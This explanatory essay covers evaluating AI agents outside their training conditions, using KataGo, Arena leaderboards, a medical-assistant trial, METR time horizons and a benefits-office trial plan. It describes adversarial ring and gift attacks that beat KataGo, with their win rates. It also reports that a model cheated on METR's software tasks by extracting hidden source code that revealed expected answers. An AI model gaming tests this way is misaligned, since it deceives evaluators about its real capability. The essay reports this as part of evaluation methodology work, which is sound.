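The developer collects positions that self-play rarely reaches, for example from human games, problem books or games the agent lost, and sets some of them aside for testing. Some of the training games then start from the remaining positions instead of an empty board. The agent plays both sides from there and, as in ordinary self-play, trains on its own search results and the outcome of the new game. The human players' later moves and results aren't used, so if a club player lost from a winning position, the agent doesn't learn from that loss that the position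 was bad.

This can fail if the policy gives White's only winning move so little probability that the search never tries it. White then keeps losing, and the results seem to confirm that the position is lost. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the notes to a set of networks from 2020, describes a remedy called "hint" positions. When a training game starts from one of these, the program makes the search look more deeply at a particular unexpected move, though the search can still reject it.

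The developer also keeps ordinary games in the mix, so that the agent doesn't forget how to play them. The share of games can differ a lot from the share of training data. If a fraction g of the games start from outside positions and record a positions each, while ordinary games record b, the outside share of the data is

g · a / (g · a + (1 − g) · b)

A game that starts on a half-full board is shorter, so it records fewer positions. If such games record 100 positions each and ordinary games record 250, then they supply only 29% of the data when they make up half of the games, and 48% when they make up 70%.

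After retraining, the evaluator tests the agent on the positions set aside and on ordinary games. The evaluator includes ordinary games because retraining can weaken the agent's play in them.

### KataGo's outside positions

The first 117 days of KataGo's 2020 run used no outside data. In the last 40 days, its developers experimented with using human and other outside positions as starting positions or hints for 5% to 10% of the data. They also hoped to teach the networks the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening.

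The developer warned in KataGo's notes that the new networks might be slightly weaker in self-play, since they also had to learn shapes that rarely came up there. They might handle new kinds of positions and other opponents better, but this had not yet been tested.

Ratings from games between KataGo networks can't show whether retraining made an agent stronger on human input. Suppose an agent misplays a certain family of positions, and against some outside opponent it wins 30% of the games that reach the family and 50% of all others. Retraining raises its score in the family to 60% but lowers its score elsewhere to 49%. If the family comes up in 0.2% of rated games, the agent's rating falls by about 7 points. If the family comes up in 20% of games from human positions, its rating on those games rises by about 36 points. A developer who relied on the self-play rating would discard the retrained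 agent, even though it is stronger on human input.

KataGo's training history gives ratings from before and after outside data was added. The 40-block network gained 74 points in the three weeks before day 117, but only 3 points between day 117 and day 145.5, going from 1,687 to 1,690. Its rating then rose to 1,919 by the end of the run, which the developers credit to reductions in the learning rate. They call the results of the outside data "mixed". The data may have slowed the network's progress, or the network may have been about to level off anyway at the old learning rate. A parallel run without outside data would have separated these explanations.

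The project's README later described a noticeable benefit in analysing situations from human games, but gave no measurements. The benefit would be fairly easy to measure because the networks from days 117 and 145.5 are only three points apart in self-play ratings, and both are available to download. An evaluator could play each against the same outside opponent from several hundred human positions, leaving out any that KataGo trained on. A large gap between their scores would show an effect that doesn't appear in the self-play ratings.

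### A week on one problem

The best-known repair of this kind concerns a single position, problem 120 of Igo Hatsuyoron, a collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Its solution involves enormous trades, races between large groups with no margin for error, and early choices whose effects appear up to 100 moves later. Earlier programs had failed to solve it, including the June 2019 version of KataGo.

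According to Jane Street, KataGo then trained on the problem for a week on 28 GPUs, starting from its strongest network. About 70% of the training games started from the problem and 30% were ordinary games. The split was even at first, but games from the problem were so much shorter that they supplied too little of the data.

Only about a sixth of the problem games began from the original position. The rest began from variations in earlier human solutions and from lines that KataGo had preferred in the first days of training. Because variations branch, almost all of a uniform sample of these positions would have come from the end of the game or close to it. The program therefore made later positions exponentially less likely, so that each move number came up about equally often. It also set the komi to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, plus a little random noise. Winning then required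 the best possible score, which is the goal of the problem.

By the end of the week, KataGo had found most of the surprising tactics that people had discovered, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves in the main line, which changed the estimated result from a 3-point win for Black to a 1- or 2-point win for White.

The rediscovered moves are weaker evidence than they look, because many training games started from positions in human solutions. KataGo never received the recommended moves as answers, but it was trained from positions in lines people had already explored. The new moves are more impressive, and early human analysis seemed to support them, though nobody had an exact solution to check them against. KataGo still misjudged some lines badly, and in others it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to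 be the right move.

Jane Street calls the work informal and exploratory. It did one run, mostly reusing settings from an earlier one, and no comparison run that started only from the original position. So it isn't clear how much the human variations helped, or whether a second run would have found the same moves.

The experiment also doesn't show whether KataGo became better at other problems, because it was tested on the same position it had trained on. That is reasonable if the goal is to solve that position. Testing it on other problems with large fights and unusual shapes, kept out of training, would have shown whether it had improved on those too. Jane Street lists how to fix these weaknesses more generally as an open question.

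A contributor later trained a larger network on the problem for close to a year. According to KataGo's page of special networks, this network, related networks and extensive human work led to significant further discoveries, so one week of training had not been enough to find everything in even this one position.

### Better on one board, worse on another

KataGo's developers released a network for 9-by-9 boards in October 2023 whose training games started from a much wider range of positions. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, these positions came from professional and amateur games, games between top programs, known blind spots, handicap patterns, and the many openings in an abandoned opening book. Some came from games in which one copy of KataGo had far more computation than the other. Three graphics processors generated the training games over several months.

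In some fast tests from varied openings, the new network was as much as 200 Elo points stronger on 9-by-9 boards than KataGo's main networks. The developers caution that the figure depends heavily on the openings and the amount of search. One program may happen to have learned the best reply in an opening while another hasn't, which produces intransitive results. With more search, both sides play closer to perfectly and draw more often, so the rating gap shrinks. An evaluator who repeats the test should publish the list of openings along with the rating.

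On the full-size board, the new network's evaluations became less accurate and drifted away from even, and it seems to have forgotten some important corner openings. Training had included only a tiny number of games on other board sizes, from 7 by 7 to 11 by 11. The developers also expect the network to play a small proportion of 9-by-9 positions worse than the main networks do, because retraining creates new blind spots as well as removing old ones. The network could therefore be weaker in a position a user cares about, despite an average gain of 200 points.

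The developers used this network to build a large book of 9-by-9 openings. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines considered draws stayed draws as the book grew, but the evaluations of some variations swung widely. For each of those variations, the evaluation before or after the swing must have been wrong, even though the network specialized in a small board.

### Repairs against an attacker

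A stronger test of a repaired agent is to play it against an opponent that searches for its remaining weaknesses. An otherwise weak attacker was found to be able to beat KataGo by capturing a ring of its stones. In December 2022, after this discovery, KataGo's developer began to start some self-play games from hand-written positions with such rings. These games made up 0.08% of self-play at first, and later a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples.

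Retraining worked against the original attacker. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack team's website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat that attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games. The team then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, and the attacker won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It had moved its ring from the corner to the middle of one side.

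Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle with later networks. Against the December 2023 network, they found another version of the ring attack and a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back at once, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The capture also brings a dead group of the attacker's back to life. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but was much less effective against deeper searches.

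The developer added positions from both attacks in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the ring attack's rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which builds larger rings, and it won 75% of its games against the May network. Testing only the two original attacks would have made the repair look successful.

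They also tried a more intensive defence of their own. They retrained the original 2022 network against the attacker, retrained the attacker against the new network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the network's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. In games against the attacker, the network learned only from its own moves, so those games supplied about 10% of its training data. In preliminary tests, a share of at least 20% often made the network much weaker in ordinary play, while a share of 5% or less slowed its progress against the attacker.

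The table gives the attackers' win rates.

| Defended network | Attack used in the repair | New attack, 4,096 visits | New attack, deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5.9% (no search) | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Network after nine rounds | About 3% (300 visits) | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |

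The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to attack, because the attackers were trained differently. The attacker built for the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% in the table, so there was a better version of the attack that the earlier attacker hadn't learned.

The nine rounds of retraining made the network harder for attackers to beat at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had won 97% of its games against the original network at that setting, while two attackers that had no access to the intermediate networks won only 4% and 5% against the defended network. At 512 visits, those two attackers still won 81% and 91%. The defended network also lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. The attack games may not be the only reason, since the retraining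 also left out handicap games, varied komi and other variety that KataGo's training usually includes.

Tseng and colleagues' third defence was the transformer that lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits.

Repairs also affect how easily people can carry out the attacks. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had won 14 of 15 games with the original attack, tried the later ones against the December 2023 network. *Positional adversarial training* reports that he needed more than 20 attempts to win with that network's ring attack at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He could make the gift attack work only when KataGo didn't search. These are single wins by a player who was gaining practice, so they show that a person can still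 win this way but not how often.

### Where KataGo stands in 2026

KataGo's developers kept adding corrections for particular blind spots through 2025. In August 2026 they switched the network to a transformer, so results for the older networks no longer describe the strongest version. The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the ratings on KataGo's site compare the new transformers only with other KataGo networks.

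Either outcome is plausible. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with roughly 41,500 for the May 2024 KataGo network, and its training didn't include ring positions from an attacker. KataGo's transformers are now part of a training run that has included such positions for years.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternate convolutional and transformer layers, which raised their network's win rate in full-size Go from 53.6% to 60.9%. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the same design resisted a set of known ring positions better than a similar convolutional network, though it still misjudged some. Those positions came from the original attack, so the comparison doesn't show how the design would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

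An evaluator could start by running the published attackers against KataGo's new transformers. If an attacker's true win rate were 2.5%, about 120 games would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one win. Any win would show that the transformers are still vulnerable. If the attackers won no games, the evaluator would learn much less, because KataGo has trained on positions from several of these attacks. The evaluator would then still have to train a new attacker.

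### New test positions for every round

Once a developer has retrained the agent on a position, its performance on that position shows only whether the retraining worked. The old positions are still worth keeping to check that later training doesn't undo the fix. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the network remained good at beating all its earlier attackers, probably because its training window was large enough to hold the games from every round. With a smaller window, it might have forgotten how to beat the earlier attackers.

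To test whether the repair generalises, the evaluator needs positions that the developer has not used and that differ from the repair positions in more than small details. If the repair used amateur games from one server, the evaluator could hold back some of those games and also collect games from another server, played after training ended. Suppose the agent's error rate was 30% on all three sets before the repair, and afterwards is 2% on the repair positions, 10% on the games held back and 27% on the new server's games. The agent has then learned much more than the individual positions, but most of what it learned applies only to the first server.

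Published positions are doubtful test material, because developers look for such positions to train on. In the forum thread *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (2021), KataGo's developer asked users to send in known blind spots in corner openings to use in training. The large network that KataGo adopted for self-play in April 2026 came from outside contributors and was trained on additional data. The contributors have released that data, so an evaluator can search it for the test positions.

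A test set also becomes less reliable if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between networks, even without training on it, because the best score is often partly due to chance. The developer can use one set to choose a network, but the published error rate should come from another that nobody has looked at.

Finding new failures is likely to take more computation than repairing them. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train the defended networks and 5,114 to train the attackers, about 18 times as much. Starting from an existing attacker takes far less. The one that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 additional GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. To compare two rounds of repair, an evaluator should give the attacker the same starting point and the same amount of computation in both. Otherwise, a lower win rate may only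 mean that the second search was shorter.

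## Apply the same checks to AI systems outside games

The questions an evaluator asks about KataGo also apply to language models, the programs behind chat assistants. A language model's score depends on the tasks and opponents used to produce it, and a good average can hide a type of request that the model handles badly. But language models are harder to test than Go programs, because users can type anything and experts may disagree about whether an answer was good, whereas Go has exact rules and every game ends with a winner. Two programs can also play 400 games overnight, while recruiting 400 human participants takes weeks, and a participant who has seen a problem can't be tested on it again as if it were new.

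The gap between test and use also has different causes in language models than in game-playing agents. A self-play agent may never have trained on the positions people reach, whereas a language model has trained on so much human text that the way people write is rarely new to it. More often, the gap arises because test questions contain every relevant fact while users leave some out, or because the developer has tuned the model to please a particular group of graders. Tests also favour tasks that a computer can mark, and much real work can't be marked that way.

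### Leaderboards built from votes

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is the closest parallel to a rating pool. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, so its scores, like Elo ratings, depend on which models are paired and how often. They also depend on the visitors, who choose the requests and judge the answers.

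Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes on coding requests and 40% of votes on everything else. If 30% of requests are about coding, X wins 46% of the votes and ranks below Y. If coding's share rises to 60%, X wins 52% and ranks above Y, although neither model has changed.

The mix of requests on Arena changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In May 2026, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these requests are longer and harder and more often involve coding. The new votes also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added terms to the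 Bradley-Terry fit to correct for both biases. However, Arena can only correct biases it has noticed, and no correction can establish which mix of requests is right.

Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing. They examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Luck usually inflates the best of 27 scores, as it inflated the top rating on KataGo's list.

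To demonstrate this, the team entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A 38-point lead corresponds to winning only about 55% of votes, so small differences can move a model many places.

In its reply, Arena disputed several of the claims. It said that any company may test several versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the two copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. It also estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. The paper's simulations suggest much larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

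Luck alone could plausibly explain Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good versions would be about 14 points too high. The larger figures require versions that really differ in how well they please Arena's visitors. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require only 27, which is easier to reconcile with the 38-point difference in the team's own experiment, though that difference comes from only one pair.

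New votes remove the luck, but they come from the same site. If a developer picks the version that Arena's visitors like best, more of their votes will confirm the choice without showing whether other people agree. With Llama 4, for example, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private tests of several versions. If a model was tested before release, its score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

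Developers can also train on the site's requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. Of the requests they saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. They trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and compared each with the same competitor on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the training mix, and 49.9% when it made up 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly.

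Arena points out that another language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure votes on the live site. MMLU is also a narrow comparison, since a model can learn to write better answers without learning any new facts. The experiment does show that practice on one source of requests can double a score on that source. (Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, as they disclose. On the share of data going to open models, the two sides now nearly agree: the paper's figures add up to 38.6%, and Arena's is 40.9%.)

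A model's ranking can depend on who votes as well as on the requests. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, and balanced the sample by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among British people under 35 and tenth among those over 54. Some of these differences are noise, because many of the lower-ranked models are practically tied, but that should affect all three comparisons. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work for Prolific, which supplied the participants.

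### People using a model for medical decisions

A vote records which answer someone liked, but a different answer may have helped them more. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well LLMs helped people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

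The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants handled one or two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
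|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated users with the same models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group did better than the people using models at naming a condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 33% of the people using a model succeeded, about 46% of the control group did. The four groups did not differ significantly in choosing an action. Overall, people chose correctly 43% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from guessing, so the models might have seemed helpful without a control group.

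In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they received the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

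Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. People had to choose among them, and 39% of the conditions they listed were correct, so they were hardly better than the models at identifying the right conditions.

Two tests that were easier to run failed to predict these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded in the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models instructed to play the patient. These simulated users did much better than people and varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the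 right action either every time or never. Their success at choosing an action only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard, and their success at naming conditions didn't predict it at all.

The simulated human in the *Overcooked* experiments made the agents' failures look worse than they were, but here most of the failure didn't show up in simulation. An evaluator therefore can't assume that tests with a simulated user will overstate failures, or apply a standard correction to the results.

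The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher test scores will lead to better results with users. The participants were also acting out a written case for a small payment. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or be too worried to read the answer carefully. (Bean and colleagues, in *Publisher Correction*, fix the axis labels on one chart and change none of the results.)

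### What a time horizon samples

Many recent claims about AI progress rely on the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

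METR gives each agent a large set of tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a horizon of eight hours, the agent would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks. This is the Elo formula in another form, with each task as an opponent whose rating is the logarithm of its human time.

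Like an Elo rating, a time horizon summarises a mixed record in one number. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who give it only the kind of task it always fails will not get a 50% success rate.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score them. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

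METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1, the task set it introduced in January 2026. The set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people at least eight hours (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. An agent that solved four of those five could have a true success rate anywhere from 28% to over 99% on tasks of that length. Running each task several times, as METR does, doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because it comes from having so few different tasks.

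The margins of error are already wide below that limit. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The human times are also noisy, and METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this could lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

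Sometimes the evaluator can't tell whether the agent succeeded. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these runs, and METR considers neither value reliable. A Go program that wins by an ugly trick has still won under the rules, but in tests like METR's the evaluator has to decide what counts as a win, and should do so before seeing the results.

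*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports on public models' abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

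METR's original study also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and follow-up work found that performance dropped substantially when METR judged the quality of the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Models have improved since these comparisons, so the exact ratios may be out of date. A horizon measured on software tasks still can't be applied to another job without testing that job.

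### A worked plan for one deployment

Suppose a regional benefits office wants to offer a chat assistant to people asking about a heating grant. The vendor reports that the assistant answers 96% of its test questions correctly. The office wants to know whether people who use it are more likely to take the right next step, such as applying, sending a missing document or appealing. The numbers in this example are invented, but the statistical formulas are real.

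About 40,000 people a year ask the office about the grant. The office divides them into four groups that don't overlap: people asking on someone else's behalf (5%), people writing in a second language (15%), other people aged 65 or over (20%) and everyone else (60%). It chooses these groups before testing, because searching through enough groups afterwards will turn up one with a bad score by chance.

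**Recorded enquiries.** The office draws 300 recent enquiries at random from each group, with at most one per person. It removes personal details and withholds the enquiries from the vendor. Two caseworkers independently write down the right next step for each enquiry, and a third settles disagreements. The office publishes how often the first two disagreed, because an enquiry they disagree on may not have a clear right answer.

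With 300 enquiries, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The overall score is the average of the four group scores, weighted by each group's share of enquirers. The office decides in advance to continue only if every group scores at least 70%.

As with recorded Go positions, nobody responds to the assistant's answer, so a good score justifies a live trial but doesn't replace one.

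In the live trial, the office randomly assigns volunteers to use either the assistant or the office's existing web pages. A caseworker later checks each case and records whether the person took the right step. Anyone who gives up counts as not having taken it, because otherwise an assistant that drove away confused people would appear more accurate.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each side of the comparison needs about

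n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For an improvement from 45% to 55%, n is about 390. The office wants to be able to detect this in every group, so it recruits 400 people per side in each of the four, or 3,200 in all. The margin of error is then about 6.9 points for each group's difference and 4.5 points for the weighted overall difference. If the office had recruited the same number of people in proportion to the groups' sizes, the overall margin would be 3.5 points, but there would be only 80 people per side in the smallest group.

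That group is also the slowest to recruit. Only 2,000 people a year ask on someone else's behalf, so if half of them agree to take part, recruiting 800 will take almost ten months. An office that can't wait that long can leave the group out of the trial, but then its claim can't cover them.

The most serious mistake here would be telling an eligible person not to apply. If this never happens in 300 enquiries from the largest group, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 240 people a year. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 enquiries with no such mistake.

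The office therefore also pays two caseworkers and two welfare advisers to spend five days each trying to cause this mistake, using only messages a real applicant might send. When a message causes it, they write 20 ordinary variations of that message and count how often the assistant repeats the mistake. The office then searches its records to see how often people send similar messages. If the testers find nothing, the office should report that they found nothing in 20 working days.

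**The conditions for withdrawal.** The office publishes these rules before the trial begins:

- It withdraws the whole claim unless the 95% interval for the overall improvement is entirely above zero.
- It withdraws the claim for any group whose interval extends below −5 points.
- It switches the assistant off if a message found in the search produces the serious mistake in more than two of its 20 variations. The vendor can fix the problem, but the office then tests the new version with messages the vendor hasn't seen.

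The rule for groups is deliberately strict. An assistant that made no difference to a group's results would fail the check for that group about 70% of the time, while one that improved them by 10 points would fail about 1% of the time. The vendor therefore bears most of the risk of an unclear result. An office without adequate web pages or a telephone line might prefer a more lenient rule, because withdrawing a useful assistant would also harm people.

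Here is one possible outcome:

| Group | Share of users | Correct on recorded enquiries | Change in right next steps, live trial | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 60% | 92% | +8 points | Stands |
| Aged 65 or over | 20% | 84% | +5 points | Stands |
| Second language | 15% | 78% | −3 points | Withdrawn |
| Asking for someone else | 5% | 86% | +7 points | Stands |
| All, weighted | 100% | 88% | +5.7 points | Stands for the other groups |

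The interval for the overall improvement is about 1.2 to 10.2 points, so the assistant passes the first rule. For people writing in a second language, it is about −10 to +4 points. The assistant may not be harming them, but the trial can't rule out a serious loss, so the office directs them to a caseworker instead.

The result applies only to the version in the trial. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the office repeats the search for failures and scores the new version on enquiries that arrived after the first test. A higher score on those enquiries would be encouraging, but the office still needs a new live trial before it repeats the claim. In Bean and colleagues' trial, Llama 3 had the highest score for naming conditions by itself, at 99.2%, but its users did worse than the control group.
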